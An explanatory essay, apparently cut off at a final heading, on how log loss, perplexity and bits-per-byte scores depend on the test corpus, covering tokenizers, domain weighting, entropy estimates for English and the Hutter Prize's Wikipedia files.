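# How the choice of test corpus shapes what compression and perplexity scores reward

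## How predicting text is turned into a score

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the text that actually came next gets a higher probability. There are two broad ways to measure how good the trained model is. One is to give it a task benchmark, which is a set of problems such as exam questions or programming exercises, and count the right answers. The other is to measure how well it predicts a test corpus, which is text it did not train on. The second method needs no questions or answer key, and it gives a single number with a precise meaning.

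The score depends on the text as well as the model. A model is rewarded for different things on Wikipedia, novels, conversation and source code, and it tends to score well on the kinds of text it trained on heavily. The choice of text has recently become a policy matter too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that AI developers should compare their models by a score of this sort and use it to inform shared safety standards.

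### Log loss and perplexity

Most language models predict text one token at a time. A token may be a short word, a piece of a long one or a punctuation mark, and each model comes with a tokenizer, a fixed rule for cutting text into tokens. The model moves through the text from left to right, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The score uses only the probability given to the token that actually came next.

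Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. The result is the log loss:

log loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

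N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave the token at that position, given everything before it. This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss, pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score zero.

The logarithm makes the penalty much larger for tokens that were given a low probability. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, one in a hundred adds 4.6, and one in a million adds 13.8. (These values are in nats. Logarithms to base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) A token at 99% adds only 0.01, so a model can gain almost nothing more on the easy parts of a text. Exaggerating a probability doesn't help either, because if a certain word follows a certain phrase 30% of the time, a predicted probability of 30% gives the lowest average loss.

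Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity ranks models in the same order as log loss, but the gaps between scores are larger. For example, when log loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.7.

### From a predictor to a compressor

The penalty uses logarithms because they connect prediction to compression. In information theory, the best possible code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, so common outcomes get shorter codes than rare ones. The log loss is therefore the size, per token, of the file that would result from compressing the text with the model's help. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the modern statement of this old equivalence and shows how to build the compressor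 with arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25, and the coder divides the interval in those proportions. The first letter is A, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45.
2. Ask the model what follows A. It now gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. (The paper's appendix prints 0.3 for the middle value, but its own interval boundaries require 0.6.) The coder divides the remaining interval in the new proportions. The second letter is I, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36.
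3. Do the same for X and the final I. The interval that remains runs from 0.322 to 0.341.
4. Write down a binary fraction precise enough to lie entirely inside that interval. Here it is 0101010, seven bits. Ordinary storage would use four bytes, or 32 bits.

The width of the last interval, about 0.019, is the product of the four probabilities. Better predictions leave a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to locate. Here −log₂ 0.019 is 5.7 bits, and the coder used seven. With exact arithmetic, the overhead stays below two bits for a whole message of any length, so it is negligible on a large corpus.

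To decompress the text, the decoder runs the same model. It finds that the number lies between 0 and 0.45, so it outputs A. It then feeds A back to the model, gets the same second set of probabilities as the encoder did, and continues until it has recovered the text exactly.

Any compressor can also be used as a predictor, with the continuations it stores in fewer bits counted as more probable. Delétang and colleagues used this to make gzip, a standard file compressor, continue a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords. The output was close to gibberish, while Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, produced fluent sentences about peers. Gzip compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3% of their original size, and the largest Chinchilla model compresses them to 8.3%.

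### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Log loss has an awkward unit, the token, and each tokenizer defines its own. A model with long tokens makes fewer predictions over the same page, and each one is harder because it covers more text. Its loss per token will be higher even if it predicts the page just as well. The remedy is to divide the total by something that no tokenizer can change, such as the number of bytes in the file:

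bits per byte = (loss in nats / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

A model with a log loss of 2.0 nats per token has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. Dividing 2.0 by ln 2 (0.693) converts the loss to 2.89 bits per token. If the tokens average 4.5 bytes, that is about 0.64 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so this model would shrink the file to about 8% of its size. A second model with a loss of 1.3 nats per token and tokens averaging 2.4 bytes has a perplexity of 3.7, about half that of the first, but it compresses the file less because it needs 0.78 bits per byte.

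*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports such differences in token length in a contest of the same name, in which OpenAI invited the public to build very small language models. The starting tokenizer had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and averaged about 2.4 bytes per token; many later entries used 8,192 tokens and averaged about 3.7. This change would have cut bits per byte by 35% if the loss per token had stayed the same, but longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rose and the real gain was smaller.

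Some researchers divide by characters instead. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports bits per character, also because the models it compares have different tokenizers. For English, the two units give nearly the same score because almost every character takes one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney) cites Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that written English cannot be compressed below about 1 bit per character. Huang and colleagues measured 0.527 for Meta's Llama 2 70B on recent web pages, so either Shannon's estimate was too high or web pages are easier to predict than the English he had in mind.

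Bits per byte makes scores comparable across tokenizers, but the tokenizer still affects how well a model learns. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia with different tokenizers. The smallest model, with 200,000 weights, compressed text to 19.3% of its original size with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, and to 22.9% with single characters. With 38 million weights, single characters did better, at 6.4% against 9.0%. The score should reflect these differences because they are real differences between the models.

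### Whether the model's own size counts

Compression contests and language-model evaluations use the same arithmetic under different rules. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, plus the size of the decompression program. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* also includes dictionaries and any other file the decompressor needs in that total. The Hutter Prize uses the same two-part principle, described in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that if program size weren't counted, a program could contain the whole text and print it on demand.

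In language-model evaluation the weights are free. The table puts Mahoney's contest figures beside those of Delétang and colleagues, for the same billion bytes.

| Compressor | Compressed text | Program or weights | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 322.6 MB | 0.04 MB | 322.6 MB |
| nncp v3.2, top of Mahoney's list | 106.6 MB | 0.63 MB | 107.3 MB |
| Chinchilla 70B | about 83 MB | about 140,000 MB | about 140,083 MB |

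Chinchilla easily gets the best score if its 70 billion weights are left out of the compressed size. Counting them at two bytes each makes the compressed version 140 times as large as the original. Greene found the same with a much smaller model and newer text. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights, needed 0.80 bits per byte on a megabyte of news from 2026, and about 4,801 once Greene added the weights at one byte each. The size of the weights is fixed, so they add fewer bits per byte as the corpus grows. Greene estimates that Qwen3-0.6B would compress about 2.88 GB of news as well as zstd, a common compressor, and do better on anything larger, even with its weights counted.

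Huang and colleagues leave out the weights because their size becomes negligible when spread over enough text. That is reasonable for a model that will process trillions of words, but it changes what the score measures. Under the contest rule, a program has to find the regularities in the text itself or include them in its code, which adds to the measured size. The evaluation rule doesn't count anything a model learned elsewhere, whether it is English grammar, the list of French kings or the article in the test corpus. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage in the table may come from memorization.

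A compressor can use a neural network and still obey the contest rule if it and the decompressor start from the same random weights and train on the text as they go, each updating only on what it has already processed. The two networks stay identical, so the weights don't have to be transmitted. The nncp program works this way, which is how a neural network fits into 0.63 MB. Parameter Golf took a middle course on size. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a limit of 16 MB on weights and code together, with no penalty for size below that. One entry used a version of the same method, scoring each piece of text before training on it. OpenAI accepted this, and it is sound as compression because a decoder would have recovered that piece by then.

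### Base models and context

Developers train a modern assistant in stages. The first and largest stage trains a model to predict the next token, which produces the base model. Later stages train it on instructions and rewards. Researchers normally compute log loss on the base model because the later stages make it a worse general predictor. Huang and colleagues note that a fine-tuned model fits exchanges of queries and responses rather than arbitrary text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two assistants built from the same base model therefore share one score, however much their later training makes them differ.

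The score also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and a corpus is far longer than that. Cutting the corpus into blocks and scoring each one separately takes less computation, but the first tokens of every block have almost nothing before them, so their loss is high. A sliding window instead moves forward in small steps and scores only the new tokens at its end. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that in the Parameter Golf contest, switching from separate blocks of 1,024 tokens to a window that advanced 64 tokens at a time lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte with the model unchanged, but took 16 times as much computation. Over the whole contest the score fell from 1.224 to 1.058, so this change in measurement accounted for about a fifth of the improvement.

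Ordinary compressors are even more sensitive to how the text is split. When Delétang and colleagues cut the Wikipedia text into 2,048-byte pieces, the length they gave the language models, gzip's output grew from 32.3% to 48.1% of the original size.

The amount of text that fits within a token limit also depends on the kind of text. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), a window of at most 512 tokens held on average 1,671 bytes of ordinary text but only 900 bytes of code, because the tokenizer cut code into shorter pieces. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the context as well as the unit. Huang and colleagues gave all their models a window of 1,900 tokens, enough for every task benchmark they used, and moved it in steps of 512.

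Once these details are fixed, the score is quite stable. Huang and colleagues drew three different samples of 131 million characters from the same pool of web pages, and a typical model's score varied by about 0.002 bits per character. Changing the kind of text had a much larger effect. On web pages, Llama 2 70B scored 0.527 and Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.559, where lower is better. Mixtral led on Python code, 0.274 to 0.287, and on mathematics papers, 0.394 to 0.429. The formula and the models were the same each time, so which model ranked higher depended on the choice of text.

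## Why a corpus score is a weighted sum of its parts

On a corpus that mixed web pages, code and mathematics papers, whether Llama 2 70B or Mixtral 8x7B came out ahead would depend on the mixture. The bits a model needs for a whole corpus are the bits it needs for the encyclopedia articles, plus those for the novels, plus those for the code, and so on. Dividing by the total number of bytes turns the score into a weighted average:

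score = Σ (share of bytes in the domain) × (bits per byte in the domain)

A domain is a part of the corpus with a common source or style, and the sum runs over all the domains. Whoever assembles the corpus sets the weights, deliberately or not, by deciding how many bytes to include from each domain. The formula does not measure how important a domain is.

Suppose a corpus contains only encyclopedic text and code. Model A needs 0.60 bits per byte on the encyclopedic text and 0.50 on the code, and model B needs 0.64 and 0.42. (These figures are invented.)

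| Code, as a share of bytes | Model A | Model B | Better score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.640 | A |
| 20% | 0.580 | 0.596 | A |
| one third | 0.567 | 0.567 | tie |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.530 | B |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.420 | B |

A leads by 0.04 on encyclopedic text and trails by 0.08 on code. Each byte of code therefore offsets A's lead on two bytes of encyclopedic text, so A falls behind overall once code makes up more than one third of the corpus.

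The same calculation works for the real models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama led by 0.032 bits per character on web pages, while Mixtral led by 0.013 on Python and 0.035 on mathematics papers. In a mixture of web pages and Python, Mixtral would score better only if Python made up more than 71% of the characters. With mathematics papers in place of Python, the threshold would be about 48%.

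### Entropy floor and excess loss

No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. The entropy floor of a domain is the number of bits per byte that even a perfect predictor would need. Whatever a model needs above that is its excess loss:

bits per byte in a domain = entropy floor + excess loss

A file of random hexadecimal digits has 16 equally likely characters, so each byte needs an average of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and no model can do better. If such a file made up 10% of a corpus, it would add 0.4 bits per byte to the score of every model that gave the 16 digits equal probability. That is most of what A or B needs for everything else, but it doesn't change which of them scores better.

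The floor is a property of the text, so it is the same for every model and cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

score of A − score of B = Σ share × (excess loss of A − excess loss of B)

A domain's influence on a ranking is therefore its share of the corpus times the spread between the models' scores on it. If all the models predict a domain equally well, it doesn't affect the ranking, even if it fills half the corpus. But a very small domain can decide the result if one model predicts it much worse than the others. For example, a model that needs 3 extra bits per byte on 2% of the corpus adds 0.06 bits per byte to its score, which is more than A's lead on encyclopedic text.

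Floors do affect percentage differences between models. On an even split of encyclopedia and code, B's score is 3.6% lower than A's. If random digits replace a tenth of that corpus, the scores become 0.895 and 0.877, and B's advantage shrinks to 2.0% even though neither model has changed. A 5% improvement on one corpus is therefore hard to compare with the same percentage on another.

### Weighting by bytes, tokens or domains

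A description such as "40% code" is ambiguous unless it specifies bytes or tokens. If a tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token on prose and 2.5 on code, a million bytes of prose come to about 222,000 tokens and a million bytes of code to 400,000, so an even split by bytes is about 64% code by tokens. These figures are also invented, but their ratio is close to the one in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*. Conversely, a corpus that is 40% code by tokens is only 27% code by bytes. Model A scores better on that corpus, while model B scores better on one that is 40% code by bytes.

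Kinds of prose also differ, though less. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) lists the average token length for nine English corpora. With the tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, web text averaged 4.79 characters per token and a collection of poetry from old books averaged 3.93. A mix with equal numbers of characters from each would be 55% poetry by tokens.

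When models share a tokenizer, dividing their total loss on a given corpus by tokens instead of bytes can't change their ranking, because each model's total stays the same. The unit matters when somebody decides how much of each domain to include, or multiplies a domain's bits per byte by its share of tokens.

Another method is to score each domain separately and average the results. In a corpus with 90 MB of encyclopedia text and 10 MB of code, code has a weight of 10% in the average over all text and 50% in the average over domains. A has the better score in the first average (0.590, against 0.618 for B), while B has the better score in the second (0.530, against 0.550 for A). Averaging over domains gives small domains more weight, but it makes the score depend on how the corpus is divided. If the code is in ten programming languages and each counts as a domain, code gets ten elevenths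 of the weight.

The overall score also depends on whether one averages log losses or perplexities. If nine domains have a perplexity of 10 and a tenth has 400,000, the mean perplexity is about 40,000, while averaging the log losses and converting back to perplexity gives 29. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues found a similar case in *Paloma* (2023), where one domain with a perplexity of 391,171 dominated an average.

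### Estimates of the entropy of English

If we knew the floors, we could tell from a score how much a model could still improve. Researchers have been trying to measure the floor for English since 1951, when Shannon described a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. A person reads a passage up to some point and guesses the next letter until they get it right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. An identical twin of the guesser could recover the text from those numbers, as a decoder with the same model does, so the numbers contain the same information as the text. Most of them are ones, and Shannon could calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy from how often each number occurred. His passages came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. With 100 letters of context, his subject got 80 of 100 letters on the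 first guess. The figure of about 1 bit per character that Mahoney cites comes from this experiment.

Later studies changed both the predictor and the text. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next letter, which reveals the probabilities they have in mind, as Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) recount in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. Ren and colleagues used Shannon's game with 683 people recruited online. Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998), in *Entropy of English text*, gave eight people the same passages from four books.

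Other studies used computers instead of human guessers. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) used a model that predicted each word from the two before it. The model was trained on 583 million words and tested on the Brown Corpus, a collection of samples from 500 documents printed in 1961. *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1997) used no training text. Its method finds the shortest string starting at each position in a book that hasn't occurred earlier in the book, and the longer these strings are, the lower the estimated entropy.

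| Study | Text | Predictor | Bits per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon | Jefferson biography | one person | between 0.6 and 1.3 |
| Cover and King | Jefferson biography | 12 people, betting | 1.29 to 1.90 |
| Cover and King | popular psychology book | 2 people, betting | 1.26 and 1.30 |
| Brown and colleagues | Brown Corpus | three-word model | 1.75 |
| Kontoyiannis | King James Bible | string matching | 0.92 |
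| Kontoyiannis | four Jane Austen novels | string matching | 1.78 |
| Kontoyiannis | two James Joyce novels | string matching | 2.12 |
| Moradi and colleagues | signal-processing textbook | 8 people | 1.62 to 2.28 |
| Ren and colleagues | *Wall Street Journal* | 683 people | 1.22 |

Kontoyiannis's three figures come from one method applied to 500,000 characters of each book, so the differences between them come from the books. The table is therefore not a series of ever better measurements of one number. He argues that different texts are different sources and should have different entropies. However, his method learns only from the book being measured, so it is especially sensitive to repetition, and the Bible is very repetitive. In a second version of the calculation, the Bible's figure fell from 1.46 to 1.10 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 400,000 characters, while Joyce's stayed at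 about 2.1 from 200,000 characters up to a million.

The predictor matters about as much as the text. Moradi and colleagues found a range of 1.62 to 2.28 for a single book by changing only the reader. Even the ranking of genres by difficulty is uncertain. Shannon wrote that newspapers, scientific work and poetry were generally somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary English, but seven of Moradi's eight readers found the signal-processing textbook the easiest of four books, which included a novel and a children's book.

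The studies also used different alphabets and amounts of context. Brown and colleagues' model predicted all 95 printable characters, including capitals and punctuation, although capitalization and spacing contributed only 0.06 of its 1.75 bits. Ren and colleagues got their figure of 1.22 bits by extrapolating to unlimited context; the lowest bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, at 70 letters. They also found that a stable estimate may take around a thousand guesses at each context length, while Shannon had only a hundred.

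Language models have since replaced human guessers, and their scores also differ widely between genres. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rose from children's stories to adult fiction to modern poetry. On the adult fiction, 925 stories from Reddit, the loss was 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, around twice what Huang and colleagues measured for an older Llama model on web pages.

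Brown and colleagues explain that a model's loss on a long sample is an upper bound on the entropy of the source, so none of these numbers is a lower limit. The gap between the loss and the entropy, called the excess loss, is due to the model's inaccuracy. A better model lowers the bound, but we still can't tell how much further it could fall. That would require knowing the true probabilities, and because a writer produces each text only once, nobody can count how often the next sentence would have come out differently.

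The floor also depends on how much context the perfect predictor can read. Scheibner and colleagues measured models' loss on text with up to about 10,000 characters of context. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss was still falling slowly at the longest contexts, and the web results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. The loss on poems was higher and seemed to level off. They write that it is unclear whether such differences come from the texts themselves or from how each genre relates to the models' training data. The high loss on poetry could therefore be mostly floor or mostly excess.

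Comparing a model's scores across domains doesn't show what it is good at. Model A needs fewer bits per byte on code than on encyclopedic text, but it may still be further from the lowest achievable score on code, if that minimum is lower than the one for encyclopedic text.

### Mistakes that disappear in the average

The bits per byte for a domain is an average over tokens, so the same weighting problem arises within each domain. Common tokens are usually easy to predict, but there are so many of them that they dominate the total. Magnusson and colleagues found that about 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of its loss. Each occurrence of a token counts once, so a comma has the same weight as a token that determines whether a passage makes sense, perhaps because that token depends on something pages earlier.

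Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that an average can hide a mistake almost completely. They study a copying task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and then has to write the same string, always choosing the bit it considers more probable. Suppose there is an infinitely long string α such that the model can copy its first N bits for every N, giving each correct bit a probability of at least c, where c is above one half. Then for any margin ε, however small, and every sufficiently large N, there is another string β of length N with two properties:

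- the model copies β incorrectly;
- its log loss on β is below −ln c + ε.

If the model is certain of α (c = 1), its loss on these wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof uses a 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues about Transformers, the design behind most current language models. The theorem says that changing one bit of a long enough input hardly changes the output probabilities, provided that the way the model represents positions in the text meets a technical condition. Most common methods meet it.

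1. Take the first N bits of α and flip one of them. Call the result β.
2. Give β to the model. Its probabilities are almost the same as before, so it writes α again and gets the flipped bit wrong.
3. That one bit incurs a large penalty, but the penalty has a ceiling, because the proof assumes that the software never lets a probability reach exactly zero.
4. The average spreads the penalty over N bits. If the model gave the correct bit a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 nats, and over 10,000 bits that adds 0.0014 to the log loss.

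Veličković and colleagues tested this with strings of all 0s and strings of 0s ending in a 1. They used a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two kinds of string converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

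The theorem proves that such strings exist, but not how often similar ones occur in real text. It is most worrying when one wrong token ruins the whole output, as in copying an account number or writing a program that has to run.

### Confidence and correctness

There is a second problem, which would remain even if every text were one token long. Log loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Imagine a test in which each token has two possible values. Model C favors the true value 90% of the time, but timidly, giving it a probability of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model D is right only 80% of the time, and gives the true value 0.9 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. (These figures are invented.) Their average losses are:

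C: 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 1.32 = 0.80 bits

D: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 1.74 = 0.47 bits

D makes twice as many mistakes as C but has a much better score. D is the better compressor because its probabilities carry more information, while C is better for someone who will only use each model's top answer. C could match D's 0.47 bits by always giving its top answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, without getting any more tokens right.

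Veličković and colleagues work out this trade-off for a model that always has the same confidence c in its choice between two values and is right a fraction a of the time:

log loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

If the confidence rises to c′, the accuracy that keeps the loss unchanged is

a′ = (old log loss + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

If a model that was right half the time raises its confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, it has to be right 72% of the time to keep the same loss. If it improves only to 70%, its loss gets worse, even though it makes far fewer mistakes. With the same rise in confidence, a model that was right 90% of the time could drop to 80% and keep about the same loss. As confidence approaches certainty, the accuracy needed to keep the same loss approaches 100%.

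Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and compared the copies' losses with their accuracy. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, the two agreed well, with a correlation of −0.94 (a perfect match would be −1, since a lower loss is better). On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with a worse loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy on the long strings had one of the worst losses there and was also one of the most confident. This is one small model on a task that Transformers are known to handle badly at new lengths, so it is weak evidence of how often loss and accuracy disagree for large models on ordinary text. But it suggests that log loss should be used more carefully on text unlike the training data.

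Changing the corpus can fix problems caused by how its parts are weighted. If a ranking depends on having too little code, one can add code and state each part's share in bytes so that others can check the choice. If the tokens that matter are rare, one can collect passages in which they are common. But adding Veličković and colleagues' wrongly copied strings would hardly help, because the loss on each string is already low; one would have to score the decisive token separately. Changing the corpus also cannot remove the trade-off between confidence and correctness, which comes from the logarithm. In the odd-or-even test, the 128-bit strings were the right text for finding which copy handled long strings best, but log loss still ranked the copies in the wrong order, and finding the best one required an answer key.

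## What encyclopedic text rewards

Wikipedia is probably the most widely used test corpus. The best-known version is enwik9, a billion-byte file from March 3, 2006 that is used in Mahoney's contest. Its first 100 million bytes form a smaller test file, enwik8. Neither file has changed since, so people can compare results from 2006 and 2026 directly.

Two contests use these files. Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark allows any hardware and pays nothing. The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds, pays an entrant who beats the record by 2% the same share of €500,000, and pays nothing for improvements below 1%. To keep the contest open to people with ordinary computers, it limits entries to one processor core, 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours, and excludes graphics chips. The prize used enwik8 from 2006 until 2020 and has used enwik9 since.

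According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record in April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in 2024 with fx2-cmix. Scores on Mahoney's list are lower because its rules are looser. In March 2026 nncp led that list, but other programs have since overtaken it. In *tufazip*, He (2026) describes a program that reached 105,388,353 bytes in September and took second place.

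Hutter wanted a "universal" corpus, and he considers Wikipedia a good snapshot of human knowledge. He argues that a program would have to understand that knowledge to compress the text as far as possible. Mahoney gives more practical reasons. Many people had edited and corrected the text, and there was a lot of it. He chose a gigabyte partly because a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing and talking processes about that much language in a lifetime. He chose English because it was the most common language online, and admits to being biased. He also argued against a much larger corpus because it would let a program judge a sentence by counting how often it had occurred instead of applying grammar.

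### What the file contains

The enwik8 file contains more than the text people see when they read Wikipedia in a browser. In *About the Test Data*, Mahoney stripped the file down to plain words one step at a time and recorded how much each step removed. The table groups his steps.

| Part of enwik8 | Share of bytes |
| --- | --- |
| Page records: title, ID number, date, editor's name and comment | 3.2% |
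| Redirects and XML tags | 0.6% |
| Codes for special characters | 3.6% |
| Citations and formatting tags | 1.6% |
| Links, with their web addresses and brackets | 11.4% |
| Templates and tables | 4.5% |
| Punctuation and other symbols | 5.0% |
| What remains: letters, digits and single spaces | 70.0% |

Hutter describes enwik9 as about 75% clean text and 25% "artificial" data, which fits these figures if punctuation counts as text. Mahoney's word counts show how much the file differs from ordinary prose. The opening and closing square brackets that mark links each occur 20 million times, three times as often as "the", and "Census" is more common than lowercase "he".

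Mahoney writes that a long run of articles on American towns, near the middle of the file, appears to have been generated automatically from a table of census data. The articles on Steuben, Summerhill and Summit Townships in Pennsylvania, for example, are close together, with about 3,000 bytes each and nearly the same wording. A compressor learns the template quickly, and its bits per byte fall well below those for the rest of the file. Most of its bits then encode the names and numbers. No program could guess most of these, so they belong to the entropy floor. A few can be calculated from others, so a program that could divide a town's population by its area to get the population density would save a few bits per town.

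The markup affects the score about as much as its share of the file would suggest. Mahoney also cleaned all of enwik9, which made it 29% smaller. The compressor paq8h, one of the best at the time, reduced the raw file to 147.2 million bytes and the clean one to 108.3 million, which is 26% less. About a quarter of its output for the raw file therefore encoded material that cleaning removes, including capital letters and punctuation as well as markup. Mahoney writes in his rationale that the non-prose parts are probably much easier to model because they follow simpler rules. That is true of XML tags, but he notes that user ID numbers are hard to compress.

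### Facts, names and vocabulary

In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter deletes 12 words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML to show what predicting them takes. A program that only matches repeated strings could restore "HTML" and "XML" before "documents", because the pair occurred earlier. Restoring "represented" takes some grammar, and restoring "two" before a list of two items takes counting. Knowing about markup languages helps to restore "attribute values".

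Encyclopedias are full of words that a model can predict well only from factual knowledge. If a model can narrow a date of birth only to the century, about 36,500 days remain possible, and encoding the date takes about 15 bits. At the prize record, 17 bytes of average text take about as many. A model that has learned the date needs almost no bits to encode it. Recognizing the subject also helps with vocabulary, since a model that identifies an article as botany can raise the probability of "genus" and "sepal" throughout.

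Under the contest rules, though, bringing in facts from outside rarely improves the score. Storing the date of birth in the decompressor also takes about 15 bits, so it saves nothing unless the date occurs more than once. Programs do better by learning from the file, where an article on a general may help predict a later one on a battle. He's program combines outside knowledge with learning from the file. It includes a small neural network that He trained in advance and compressed to 4.33 MB, about 4% of the total size. The program copies the two layers of this network into a larger one with 12 layers and 163 million weights, which keeps learning as it compresses the text.

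### Gains from the order of the articles

The prize-winning programs descend from PAQ, a series of compressors that Mahoney began in 2000. They run many simple predictors at once, each using a different part of the context, such as the last few letters or the last word. A small neural network learns how much weight to give each predictor. Over the years, programmers have added steps that help only on Wikipedia, or only on enwik9.

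The most striking of these steps changes the order of the articles. Artemiy Margaritov used it in starlit, which won the prize in 2021. Mahoney describes how it works:

1. Rearrange the articles so that similar ones come one after another, using a list that Margaritov prepared in advance.
2. Replace common words with short codes from a dictionary, and compress the result.
3. After decompression, sort the articles by title, which restores the original order.

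The list and the dictionary together add about 277,000 bytes to the program. Mahoney's records of another program, cmix, give an idea of what they save. Version 19 of cmix adopted improvements from starlit and one other prize entry, and its output for enwik9 shrank by 4.2 million bytes, or 3.7%. On enwik8, where starlit leaves the articles in place, the output shrank by only 345 bytes. Reordering probably accounts for most of the gain on enwik9, though some may come from the other changes. By comparison, the four prizes awarded for enwik9 so far were for improvements of 1.0% to 1.6%.

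Reordering helps because these programs predict best from text they have just processed. A program that could make full use of a related article from 500 million bytes earlier would gain much less from having it moved closer. Reordering therefore compensates for this weakness without removing it, and it relies on a list, prepared beforehand, of which articles belong together.

Later winners took this further. The changes in *fx2-cmix* include a new article order, a transformation for Wikipedia's format, and some language processing. On Mahoney's list, its total is 110.4 million bytes, compared with 125.1 million for paq8px, a general-purpose compressor with no special treatment for enwik9. Some of that 12% difference comes from tuning to the file and some from better prediction, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

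Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the programs learn syntax, semantics or just formatting, and whether one that does better is more intelligent. He suspects that recent entries are overfit to enwik9, though PAQ8 doesn't appear to be. The prize's rules allow a program to be tuned to the benchmark, even if it fails on any other input.

### Hutter's and Mahoney's answers

In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter accepts that the top programs may be somewhat tuned to enwik9, but he argues that the big gains will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, and that these will compress other text well too. He counts tables and links as part of human knowledge because people made them as well. He also argues that as long as three quarters of the file is natural language, compressing it remains a hard AI problem whatever the rest contains.

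Mahoney says the only way to prevent tuning is to keep the test data secret, but he wanted anyone to be able to check the results. He expected tuning by hand to do worse anyway. Researchers had been writing linguistic knowledge into programs for 50 years, including 22 years on a single project, Cyc, and he thought this had always failed because it took too much effort. He thought it would be easier to write a program that learned from any text.

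Mahoney was largely right about learning. In 2023 he pointed out that the top compressors used neural networks, as large language models did. But his argument concerns rules of grammar and facts about the world, which are slow to write by hand. A list that puts the articles in a better order is easy to make, and it probably gained more than any single prize-winning improvement on enwik9. An improvement of 1%, enough to win money, is therefore weak evidence that a program understands more than the one before it.

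The scores have also passed a level that once seemed significant. In 2006 Mahoney wrote that no program had reached 1 bit per character, his estimate for written English. The program by He reaches 0.84 bits per byte, counting its own size, but few people would call a network of 163 million weights a general intelligence. The comparison is loose, because the estimate was for plain letters and spaces, and Mahoney's own standard was predicting this particular file as well as a person could. Mahoney calls compression of one file a limited measure of intelligence, but a concrete way to study how much structure a model captures.

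### WikiText-103 and free memory

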